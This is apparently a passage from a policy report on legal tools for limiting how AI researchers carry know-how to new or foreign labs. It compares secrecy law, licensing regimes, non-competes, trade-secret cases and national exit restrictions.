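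The courts have never settled whether the Constitution allows the government to silence someone who has worked out such a secret independently. They came close in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), which arose when *The Progressive* magazine planned an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, who wrote it, said he had used only unclassified sources. U.S. District Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication and held that the statute was neither vague nor too broad as applied to the article. He doubted that anyone could build a bomb from it, but thought it could give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". A departing AI researcher's memory of failed experiments helps a new lab in much the same way.

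Judge Warren reasoned that wrongly banning publication would damage a precious freedom, but that wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war. The magazine appealed. A newspaper then published a letter by a private citizen, Charles Hansen, that disclosed the secret, and several other newspapers threatened to print it. The government gave up and the appeals court vacated the injunction, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The case shows that one judge found the argument persuasive, and that a ban can fail once other people can work out the secret.

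### Vetting individuals in British finance

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in March 2016, after politicians complained that few senior bankers had answered for the 2008 financial crisis. It now also covers insurers and most other licensed financial firms.

A firm's most senior people, such as the chief executive and the head of risk, need a regulator's approval before they start. Each has a written statement of her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, regulators can penalise her personally if they show that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The firm itself must certify every year that other staff who could cause serious harm, such as traders, are fit for their jobs. Nearly all employees must follow a short set of conduct rules, including duties to act with integrity and to be open with regulators.

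A firm that hires someone for a senior or certified role must ask her employers of the past six years for references. Those employers must disclose any breach of the conduct rules that led to discipline. They must also correct the reference if they discover misconduct after she leaves, so resigning early doesn't give her a clean record.

These duties can apply to a start-up from its first day, because British financial licensing depends on what a firm does. A three-person company that manages other people's investments needs a licence before it begins, whereas the main American AI laws would not cover a three-person lab until it started a very large training run. A manager who leaves for an unlicensed industry or another country no longer has continuing duties under the British regime, but regulators can still punish her for earlier misconduct.

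Evaluations are favourable but not very rigorous. In a 2020 review by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, about 95 percent of the firms surveyed thought the regime had improved individual behaviour. Some may have answered more favourably because they were responding to their own supervisor. A 2019 review by the Financial Conduct Authority, the other main regulator, found that banks often could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their business.

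Regulators have rarely imposed penalties. They fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower, and fined a former technology chief at TSB £81,620 in 2023 over a failed computer migration. Penalties could be rare because managers behave better or because breaches are hard to prove. Firms complain about paperwork and slow approvals, and in July 2025 the Treasury proposed taking the certification rules out of legislation so that regulators could simplify them.

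Financial advisers in the United States have public disciplinary records, but these do not always keep them out of the industry after misconduct. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about half of advisers who commit misconduct lose their jobs, and that 44 percent of those who lose their jobs find another in the industry within a year. An AI lab that cared little about safety might likewise ignore a bad reference, or even welcome one.

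### How the laws compare

| Law | Who is bound | For how long | Trigger | Domestic start-up? | How breaches come to light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US-person control | Americans anywhere, and anyone in the US | While that status lasts | Knowing support for listed weapons, military-intelligence or chip activities | Only for its foreign dealings, in most cases | Company checks, self-reports, investigations |
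| Part 810 | Anyone under US jurisdiction | No end date | Help to a foreign nuclear programme | Only for foreign dealings or foreign staff | Required reports; a confession in the Ho case |
| Defense services | US persons | While that status lasts | Military help to foreigners | Only for foreign dealings or foreign staff | Licence records; press and FBI in Project Raven |
| Limits on former intelligence staff | Holders of designated posts | Permanent for six countries, 30 months for others | Security work for a foreign government | Only if a foreign government directs or mostly funds it | Yearly self-reports |
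| Restricted Data | Anyone who has the data | Until declassified | Disclosure | Yes | Publication, security investigations |
| UK senior managers regime | Most staff of licensed financial firms | While in the job; references cover six years | Working for a licensed firm | Yes, if it needs a licence | Employer reports, references, whistleblowers |

### A personal duty for AI researchers

A legislature could adapt any of these laws to AI. In the United States, a criminal version would have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of speech and be clear enough for an ordinary person to know what it forbids.

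A rule modeled on Restricted Data would bar anyone from disclosing a designated training method to a person without clearance. It would cover spin-outs, and it would bind foreigners as well as Americans, at least while American authorities could arrest them. But it would probably fare worst in court. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and a training method can be a few lines of mathematics. Judge Warren justified his order by pointing to thermonuclear war, whereas an AI method might improve a translation app as well as a dangerous model. If methods were secret from the moment someone devised them, a student could also break the law by publishing her own idea. A published list would make clear which methods were covered, but it would also reveal the information the rule was meant to protect.

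**A version of the US-person control** could forbid Americans to help named foreign labs train models above a set size without a licence. Naming the labs would make the rule fairly clear and help avoid the confusion caused by the chip rule. The China Project describes chaotic meetings in which companies, customers and officials tried to work out what that rule required. The speech problem also looks manageable. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to designated foreign terrorist groups, even for peaceful purposes, while leaving people free to speak independently. The precedent is helpful but not decisive, because the Court expressly did not suggest that Congress could extend the ban to domestic organisations, and a commercial lab is not a terrorist group. Foreign researchers would be bound only while they lived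 in the United States or kept a green card.

A duty modelled on **Part 810** would require permission to share skills or working knowledge of frontier training with anyone in an unapproved country. It would describe what researchers carry with them better than a duty based on any other law, but it would also be the vaguest. Uranium enrichment is a recognisable activity with few uses, while the skills for training a frontier model overlap with those for training a medical one. Ho's case suggests that even the nuclear rules can be unclear. According to King's College London, he had discussed the work with Energy Department officials, who confirmed that one provision didn't apply, but he later pleaded guilty under another. A foreign researcher could sign a promise like the one in Part 810, but it would be hard to enforce after she went home unless her country agreed by treaty to punish her.

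The defense-service rules would support a narrower ban on adapting AI models for foreign armed forces. ArentFox Schiff, a law firm, calls help to foreign intelligence "a murky area" under the current definition. A 2024 State Department proposal would have explicitly added such help to the definition, but the definition had not changed by June 2026. The proposal described the forbidden help broadly and then listed exemptions, and an AI rule drafted the same way could exempt ordinary commercial work. Free speech would still be an issue, because Brown University's *Defense Services* says that training a foreign military unit can count as a defense service even when the information used is public.

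**British-style approval** would make a named manager at each licensed lab personally responsible for safety and require labs to pass on records of serious misconduct. The manager would have to take "reasonable steps", a loose standard that their written responsibilities would narrow. The rule would restrict little speech and apply equally to foreign managers. It would not cover an approved manager who left to found an unlicensed lab, unless the law required a licence for the activity itself from the start.

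The most useful model for departures is probably the **reporting duty for former intelligence staff**. A similar rule could require people who leave designated research posts at covered developers to tell a regulator about any new job they take in frontier AI, at home or abroad, for perhaps three years. Giving people written notice that a post is designated, and a chance to decline it, would remove most doubt about who was bound. If 7 to 21 percent of 5,000 technical staff leave their lab each year, the regulator would receive 350 to 1,050 first reports a year, and far fewer if only senior researchers had to file. If forty people reported joining the same new company, the regulator would learn of the spin-out before any training run began.

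A reporting duty still raises constitutional questions. Intelligence officers accept limits as a condition of government service, and the Supreme Court enforced one such agreement against a former CIA officer in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). AI researchers work for private companies, so Congress would need to justify the duty as ordinary regulation of a dangerous industry. Requiring researchers only to report a new employer is much easier to defend than banning them from taking the job. Foreign researchers could accept the same duty before receiving access, but those who moved abroad could stop reporting with little risk unless they wanted to return.

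## Can employment contracts and trade-secret law hold researchers back?

Employment contracts can delay a researcher who wants to join a rival, and trade-secret law can punish one who takes files, but neither does much to stop her from using what she remembers. In California, home to most of the leading American labs, an employer can't enforce a promise not to join a competitor. In Britain, Google DeepMind reportedly keeps some researchers away from rivals for up to a year. The employer also decides whether to enforce these restrictions, and can usually waive them when that suits its business.

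### Four tools

A **non-compete** is a promise not to work for or start a competitor for some time after leaving. An employee on **garden leave** has resigned but stays employed and paid, without working, through a long notice period, so she can't start another job until it ends. A **confidentiality clause** lets her take any job but forbids her to use or disclose her old employer's private information.

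**Trade-secret law** imposes a similar duty on people who signed no agreement, including a new employer that knows it has received stolen information. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. A rival that works out the same method independently does not violate the act.

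| Tool | Usual length | Who can enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-compete | Six months to two years | The employer |
| Garden leave | The notice period, often three to twelve months | The employer, which must keep paying |
| Confidentiality clause | Often no end date | The employer |
| Trade-secret law | As long as the information stays secret | The owner, or prosecutors in criminal cases |

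An employer can waive its own claims, but it can't stop a prosecution. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 prevents a court from barring someone from a job merely because of what she knows. Any conditions the court places on her new work must be based on evidence that she threatens to misuse a secret.

### Where non-competes are enforceable

California has refused to enforce non-competes since 1872. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain anyone from a lawful profession, and since 2024 the state has applied this to agreements signed elsewhere. One exception covers people who sell a business, so a company that buys a start-up can bind its founders to a non-compete. California courts also reject the theory of "inevitable disclosure", which allows judges in some other states to bar an employee from a new job because she could hardly do it without using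 her old employer's secrets.

In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission tried to extend something like California's rule to the whole country by banning nearly all non-competes, which it estimated covered 30 million workers. A federal judge in Texas set the ban aside that August, before it took effect, holding that the commission lacked the power to issue it. The commission dropped its appeal in September 2025, so state law still governs non-competes. Minnesota bans new ones, while Florida passed a law in 2025 that supports restrictions of up to four years on some highly paid staff.

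British courts enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets, and goes no further than reasonably necessary. In 2023 the government proposed a three-month limit on non-competes, which would not have applied to garden leave, but it did not legislate. In November 2025 a later government asked for views on options that included a complete ban.

Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind held some of its British researchers to non-competes of six months, or a year for senior staff, and paid them not to work during that time. Google replied that its contracts met market standards and that it used non-competes selectively. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote publicly that DeepMind staff regularly contacted him in despair about their restrictions.

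After a year's leave, much of what a researcher knew about a specific model would be stale, though her judgement about how to run experiments would probably last longer. If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, it would grow about tenfold in that year. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months.

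Chinese law allows longer non-competes than DeepMind's. Under the Labour Contract Law, a non-compete can bind senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality for up to two years after they leave. The employer must pay them monthly during that period. If the contract sets no amount, an employee who has complied can claim 30 percent of her former average pay. The employer can release her early, but she can then demand three more months of compensation. A researcher who leaves a lab in San Francisco, by contrast, can start at a competitor the next day.

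### What the AI cases had to prove

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took thousands of pages about the chips and software Google uses to train large models. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), trial evidence showed that he uploaded the material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. He downloaded it to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. By then he had founded an AI company in China and told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

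A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. For the espionage counts, prosecutors also had to show that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out those counts because there was too little evidence of that, but upheld the theft verdict (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

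Ding's sentence was 11 months and 29 days. That is short, but it exceeds the sentencing guidelines' range of zero to six months, which the judge considered too lenient (Rosen, 2026, *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan, and on a Chinese start-up investor, MiraclePlus, along with three related entities. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The sanctions affect a foreign firm directly, without any decision by Google, but they only make it harder for the firm to raise money.

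Elon Musk's company xAI had less success in civil court. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had copied confidential files. The next month Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from generative-AI work at OpenAI. xAI then sued OpenAI, claiming that several former xAI employees had taken information, including source code for xAI's chatbot, Grok.

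Judge Lin permanently dismissed the case against OpenAI in June 2026. xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, or that he disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* adds that xAI did not plausibly allege that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its information. An employer therefore needs evidence against the new firm as well as the person who left. Such evidence should be easier to find against a spin-out, because the founders who took the files also run the company.

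The largest case of 2026 concerns hardware. In July, Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu. It alleges that one former employee kept a company laptop, used a login bug to enter Apple's network and downloaded dozens of confidential files (The Irish Times' *Apple sues OpenAI and two former employees for alleged theft* (2026)). Apple also alleges that the two men learned more of its secrets while interviewing Apple staff for jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). OpenAI and both men deny wrongdoing.

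In October the judge indicated that he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026). OpenAI then agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues (Mendes, *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*, 2026). On 27 November it filed counterclaims accusing Apple of obtaining OpenAI's secrets through an employee who returned to Apple after six months. Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026) gives a trial date of 19 July 2027. Even if Apple wins, most of the 400 people who OpenAI says have moved from Apple would keep their jobs.

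All these cases depend on files. Downloading a file leaves a record of who did it and when, and a lawyer can show the document to a jury. In principle, though, memorising a secret instead of copying it is no defence. The Ohio Supreme Court held in *Al Minor & Associates v. Martin* (2008) that a client list could be a trade secret even though a former employee had memorised it. According to the official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, even the results of expensive research proving that a process does not work can qualify.

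That commentary seems to cover the most valuable knowledge an AI researcher takes to a new job, which is knowing which ideas failed at full scale. But her old employer would have to show that the new lab used this knowledge, and the only evidence might be that the lab never ran certain experiments. The defence could also argue that her choices came from general skill, which the law lets her use.

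### Liang Mong-song

Liang Mong-song, a senior research director at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, left the company in February 2009. He had agreed not to work for a competitor for two years. During that time he began teaching at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, which has close links to Samsung. He joined Samsung in July 2011, a few months after the restriction ended.

TSMC sued Liang in Taiwan later that year. Part of its evidence was an expert comparison of chips, which found that Samsung's manufacturing processes had grown more like TSMC's. In 2014 an appeal court ordered Liang not to disclose TSMC's secrets or the names of its research staff to Samsung, and not to work for Samsung before the end of 2015. TSMC did not need to find a stolen file to get this order, which Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld in August 2015.

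By then Samsung had begun mass production of its 14-nanometre chips, ahead of TSMC's comparable process. The order kept Liang out of Samsung for a while, but it came nearly three years after he had joined the company and could not undo what he had already taught colleagues there. It also applied to only one competitor and for a limited time. In 2017 Liang became joint chief executive of China's SMIC, which was mass-producing 14-nanometre chips about two years later and shipping 7-nanometre-class chips by 2022.

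Nobody can say how much of this was due to Liang, because both companies had thousands of other engineers. The case does show that a court can restrict a person after his non-compete has expired. A similar case in AI would be harder to prove. A chip's structure can reveal how its maker built it, but a rival usually can't inspect a closed model, and even published weights reveal little about the experiments behind them.

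### Do non-competes reduce movement?

Michigan had banned non-competes since 1905, but in 1985 legislators repealed the ban, apparently by accident, while rewriting the state's antitrust law. This made Michigan an unusually good place to test whether non-competes reduce mobility. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patent records to compare how often inventors changed employers in Michigan and in states that still did not enforce non-competes, before and after the repeal. Inventors' mobility in Michigan fell by about 8 percent relative to those states, and by more among inventors with narrow specialities or skills specific to their firm.

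An 8 percent reduction would not change much for AI. If 350 to 1,050 of a leading lab's 5,000 technical staff leave each year, it would prevent about 30 to 85 departures. The effect on people who had signed a non-compete may have been larger, since the study covered inventors whether or not they had one. AI researchers are also highly specialised, which points to a larger effect, but billion-dollar offers from investors, which patent holders in 1980s Michigan did not have, could weaken it.

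Hawaii later did the opposite, banning non-competes for technology workers in 2015. Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues found in *Locked In?* (2022) that mobility rose by about 11 percent and new hires' pay by about 4 percent. Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara found in *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020) that people who had signed non-competes were less likely to move even in states that would not enforce them. Some employees evidently don't know their rights, but a leading AI researcher negotiating with a rival will usually have a lawyer to explain them.

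Non-competes can also push people further away. Marx, Jasjit Singh and Fleming studied Michigan again in *Regional disadvantage?* (2015) and found that enforcing non-competes led inventors to leave for states that did not enforce them, and that more productive inventors were especially likely to go. For an AI regulator, this might be worse than no restriction, since a researcher who would have joined a start-up across town might instead join one in another country.

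Ronald Gilson, a law professor, argued in 1999 that California had gained from refusing to enforce non-competes. Silicon Valley and the Route 128 area around Boston had both been centres of the electronics industry, but Massachusetts enforced the agreements. In California engineers moved freely, so each company lost some secrets to other firms and learned others from its new hires. Each company would have preferred to keep its staff, but Gilson thought the region did better because none of them could. He also thought trade-secret suits were too slow and costly to replace non-competes. Other differences between the regions could explain part of California's lead, but the evidence from Michigan and Hawaii supports his claim that non-competes reduce mobility.

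Gilson treats the movement of know-how to new companies as the benefit, but a licensing authority would worry about it. A government that restricted this movement for safety would have to expect some loss of innovation, including in firms that pose no danger.

### Private rights as a public safeguard

Employers decide for commercial reasons whether to enforce employment contracts and trade-secret rights. A company may try to stop a researcher from joining a careful competitor but do nothing when one joins a reckless lab in a different market. It can also waive its claims in exchange for money. When Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024, it reportedly paid about $30 million, on top of the licence fee, for a waiver of legal claims over the hiring. A regulator that had relied on those claims would have had no say in the waiver.

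The restrictions also apply whether the new employer is better or worse on safety. A DeepMind researcher who thinks another company takes safety more seriously has to wait as long as one who wants fewer rules. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety, and a strict non-compete would have delayed them too.

Confidentiality terms can do more direct harm if they keep people from warning the public. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected crime, but a researcher worried about a risk that involves no lawbreaking has less protection.

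Contracts and trade-secret suits can also **entrench** large labs, which can afford to pay idle researchers and pursue lawsuits for years, while a start-up may fold before trial. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* cites lawyers who say that AI companies increasingly use these suits against competitors and former employees. OpenAI, itself a large firm, makes a similar complaint about Apple. It alleges in its counterclaims that Apple encourages staff to work on personal devices and accounts, prevents a clean separation when they leave, and uses the result to "monitor and ensnare departing employees" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026)). Apple calls the counterclaims an attempt to distract from its own case.

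### Making them a condition of the licence

Supporters of licensing have a good reply to the point about waiver. A licence could require each covered developer to put its most knowledgeable researchers on six months' paid leave when they resign, and bar the developer from shortening the leave without the regulator's consent. The employer would then be carrying out a public duty. The regulator could approve an early release for anyone joining a safety institute or a university, or leaving frontier AI altogether.

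The cost of paid leave looks manageable. On the earlier estimate, between 140 and 420 people a year leave a leading lab for somewhere other than a large rival. Assuming each earned $1 million a year, six months' leave for all of them would cost the industry $70 million to $210 million a year. By comparison, Discovery Loop alone raised $1.2 billion. In California, the legislature would probably have to create an exception to section 16600, or Congress would have to override it.

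Entrenchment would get worse if the rule let researchers move freely between covered developers but made those leaving for other firms wait. One solution is to end the leave as soon as the new employer, whatever its size, accepts the same safety duties as the old one. A spin-out's founders could then start work at once by accepting those duties, and founders who refused would have to wait six months.

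Making a company sue over stolen secrets would be harder, because a reluctant plaintiff can easily lose a case. The government would do better to act itself. The Attorney General can already ask a court for an injunction against criminal trade-secret theft, and a licence could require labs to keep the access records that such a case depends on. Neither power would work against a researcher who left with no files, and a court order from California or London might have little effect on one who had moved to a country that would not enforce it.

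## What happens when states restrict where researchers may go?

Some governments try to keep researchers within reach of their courts through exit restrictions, which stop a person from leaving the country or require permission first. China reportedly requires leading AI staff at private companies to get approval before travelling abroad. Such a rule can prevent a move to a foreign lab, but not a move to an unlicensed start-up in the same city. South Korea and Taiwan have narrower rules that cover particular technologies or destinations. In the 1950s the United States stopped a rocket scientist from leaving for five years and then let him go, and China's missile programme benefited from his departure.

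### China's measures since 2025

China began by advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025). Officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that the Americans would detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Canada had arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at American request in 2018, and she spent almost three years there. According to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, the warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province, and there was no official ban.

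Within weeks, according to NDTV, The Information reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was holding the passports of key research staff to stop them going abroad without approval. DeepSeek then had about 130 employees. The Decoder notes that nobody had confirmed how many of them the rule affected, or whether it came from the company or the government.

The case of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, is better documented. Fortune (2026) reports that Manus began in Beijing, announced a move to Singapore in July 2025, and agreed in December to sell itself to Meta and close its Chinese operations. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, called the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials then told them they could travel within China but not leave it, according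 to The Standard's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*. Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law".

In April the commission ordered Meta to undo the purchase. *Meta is unwinding its $2 billion AI acquisition* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that both men were still unable to travel abroad in early July. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports that by September Manus was operating independently under its founders again. It is unclear whether the two men can now leave China. They had been living in Singapore, so the restriction worked only because they came to Beijing when the commission asked, and other founders abroad may refuse a similar request.

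In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that staff on strategically important AI projects at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official permission to leave China (The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*). In September it reported that the rule had been extended to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, who need approval even for short trips (黃, 2026, *怕都跑去美國？*, a Taiwanese summary of the report). Some people under the rule can still travel, and it is unclear whether it applies to all of their families.

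Most of these accounts rely on unnamed sources. They include the reports of the travel advice, the DeepSeek passports, the approval system and the bar on the Manus founders, for which the Financial Times cited three people. The order to undo the Manus sale is public, and AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026) quotes the company's statement about leaving Meta.

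Since 1 July, China's rules on outbound investment have restricted sending technical staff abroad, or giving technical guidance across borders, in connection with prohibited exports. A State Council regulation on exit and entry followed on 15 September. It lets the commerce ministry and other central departments stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security, according to Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), an unofficial translation.

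Other exit bans in the same article last between six months and three years, but this one has no set limit. The department must give the person written reasons and tell her how to challenge the decision, unless that could affect national security or a criminal investigation. An AI researcher's case could easily fall under that exception, so she might first learn of the ban at the airport.

The published regulation is narrower than the system Bloomberg describes. The lawyers Song and Guan (2026) read it as requiring an actual violation, so a person's job or employer alone is not enough. The reported approval system seems to depend on a person's job, and its legal basis may be an older law that lets central departments stop anyone who could endanger national security from leaving. A Taiwanese official, Shen Yu-chung, complained that the new regulation would "legalize" border practices that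 previously had no legal basis (BNN Bloomberg, *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners*, 2026). China's internet regulator responded to public worry by saying the measures target illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers (ABC News, *China can block citizens from leaving over national security*, 2026).

Companies will probably be more cautious than the text of the rules requires. Song and Guan advise them to review export rules before an employee joins a foreign competitor or a core team relocates, and to consider whether even a conversation could count as a transfer of controlled technology.

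### South Korea and Taiwan

In **South Korea**, a 2006 law on industrial technology lets the government designate "national core technologies", such as advanced memory chips, displays and batteries, whose loss could seriously harm national security or the economy. A company that holds one must sign agreements on confidentiality and job changes with the specialists who work on it. Engineers do not need the government's permission to travel.

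Anyone who leaks a core technology abroad faces at least three years in prison and, since July 2025, a fine of up to 6.5 billion won, or about $4.5 million. Prosecutors previously had to prove that the person intended the technology for use abroad, but now they need to prove only that the person knew it would go there. The 2025 amendment also covers brokers who arrange a leak.

The Federation of Korean Industries counted 33 first-instance judgments under the law in 2021, including 20 acquittals, nine suspended sentences and only two prison sentences. Sentences for the most serious leaks have since become longer. In February 2025 a Seoul court of first instance sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory-chip technology to China's CXMT. That December prosecutors charged ten more people over CXMT and alleged that one engineer had copied out hundreds of manufacturing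 steps by hand, which leaves no record of a download.

Courts can enforce the job-change agreements faster than the state can complete a prosecution. In early 2024 a Seoul court barred a former SK hynix engineer from working for the American chipmaker Micron until July, with a penalty of 10 million won for each day he violated the order. But the engineer had already joined Micron, and only about five months of the two-year restriction remained.

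Taiwan restricts some researchers' travel, but only to mainland China. Under a 2022 amendment to its law on relations with the mainland, people who work on a "national core key technology" with more than a set amount of government funding must get permission from an official panel before they go. The requirement continues for three years after they leave the work. Violators face fines of NT$2 million to NT$10 million (roughly $60,000 to $300,000). The first list, published in December 2023, named 22 technologies, including chip manufacturing at 14 nanometres or below.

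An engineer whose work has no such funding needs no permission to travel to China, and nobody needs it to fly to Seoul or San Francisco. The rule would not have stopped Liang Mong-song, who went from TSMC to South Korea before he joined China's SMIC. Taiwan relies on other laws for these cases. Between late 2020 and March 2025, its investigators opened more than 100 inquiries into Chinese companies suspected of recruiting engineers illegally. In August 2025 prosecutors brought the first charges under a new national-security offence, against three engineers accused of taking details of TSMC's 2-nanometre process. Tokyo Electron, the company that allegedly benefited, is a Japanese supplier, so a rule about travel to China would not have helped.

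| | China | South Korea | Taiwan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is bound | Reportedly, leading AI staff and some relatives; under the published rule, people who break technology-export rules | Anyone who leaks a listed technology | People on listed technologies with enough government funding |
| What they may not do | Leave the country | Pass the technology abroad | Visit mainland China without permission |
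| Main penalty | Exit ban with no set end | At least three years in prison | Fine of up to NT$10 million |
| How long it lasts | Unclear | While the technology is listed | Three years after leaving the work |

Because Taiwan ties its restrictions to public money, the state has a fairly good reason to ask for something in return. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* makes a similar argument for democracies in general. It rejects Chinese-style travel controls but suggests that where the public pays to train or support important researchers, the state may reasonably ask for cooling-off periods, repayment, or reports on later jobs. These conditions would cover few people at American AI labs, because private investors pay for most of the work there.

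### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen came to the United States from China on a scholarship in 1935. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, advised the American military on rockets, and applied for citizenship in 1949. In June 1950 the government withdrew his security clearance because it suspected he had joined the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. His biographer Iris Chang found no proof of the charge (*Thread of the Silkworm*, 1995).

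Without a clearance, Qian could do little of his work, and he decided to go home. Officials seized his luggage, detained him for about two weeks and began deportation proceedings, but another part of the government refused to let him leave because of what he knew. He spent five years under restrictions in Los Angeles while his knowledge of secret projects went out of date. He sailed in September 1955, after talks in Geneva in which US officials were also trying to free Americans held in China.

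A year later Qian was running China's new missile research academy. China launched its copy of a Soviet missile in 1960 and, in 1966, a nuclear warhead on a missile of its own design. Qian was only partly responsible for this, because the Soviet Union supplied sample missiles and advisers until 1960 and many other engineers worked on the programme. He contributed mostly an ability to choose projects, train young engineers and organise a large effort, and five years of waiting had done little to reduce that ability.

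Qian Xuesen had been trying to become an American before the government treated him as a suspect, and without that treatment he might well have stayed for good. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who had wanted to keep him in the country, later called his treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did". This history weakens the case that supporters of exit restrictions could argue, that the mistake was to release him.

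The same mistake may have occurred on a larger scale after 2018, when the US Justice Department's China Initiative began investigating scientists for undisclosed links to China. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie and colleagues, found that more scientists of Chinese descent left the United States after the initiative began. Many of the 1,304 surveyed felt unsafe and had considered leaving. The pandemic and better funding in China probably explain some of the departures. The Australian essay suggests that Song-Chun Zhu, an AI researcher, left the University of California, Los Angeles, for Beijing in 2020 both because China offered him a lavishly funded institute and because his identity had become a source of suspicion in America.

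An entity-based rule could have the same effect if it made foreign researchers feel unwelcome at licensed labs.

### The right to leave

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights provides that "everyone shall be free to leave any country, including his own". A government may restrict this right only by law, and only where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights of others. Any restriction must also be consistent with the other rights in the covenant, such as freedom from discrimination.

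The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, explained these conditions in its General Comment No. 27 (1999). The law must set precise criteria and must not give officials unlimited discretion. The restriction must be able to achieve its purpose, be the least intrusive measure that would do so, and be proportionate to the interest it protects. In an example that bears directly on AI researchers, the committee said that a state may not stop a person from leaving merely because she holds "State secrets".

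The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result in *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), under a separate European treaty. Bartik had worked for a Russian rocket developer and had signed an undertaking about secrets. After he left the job, Russia refused for years to give him a passport for foreign travel, although he only wanted to make a private visit. The court found that this violated his right to leave, partly because he could have passed on whatever he knew without going abroad or meeting anyone.

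That reasoning works less well for tacit knowledge, which researchers pass on mainly by working beside people. A government could argue that stopping a researcher with this knowledge from moving abroad achieves more than stopping someone who has memorized a few documents. But it would then have to explain why the researcher couldn't do much of the same work by video call.

The covenant binds South Korea and the United States, and Taiwan made it part of domestic law in 2009. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it, so its only obligation is not to defeat the treaty's purpose. American courts also let the government restrict travel in some cases. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court allowed the State Department to revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing American agents abroad. The ruling rested on Agee's conduct, so it gives less support to a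 ban on someone who has only resigned and accepted a job.

A rule could make all 5,000 technical staff at leading labs ask permission to leave the country. Sheehan and Zhuang's data imply that about 2 percent of leading Chinese researchers in America move abroad each year. If the lab staff moved at the same rate, the rule would restrict 5,000 people in order to review about 100 moves, most of them harmless. A duty to report the new job would reveal the same moves and burden researchers far less, so the permission rule would probably fail the least-intrusive-measure test.

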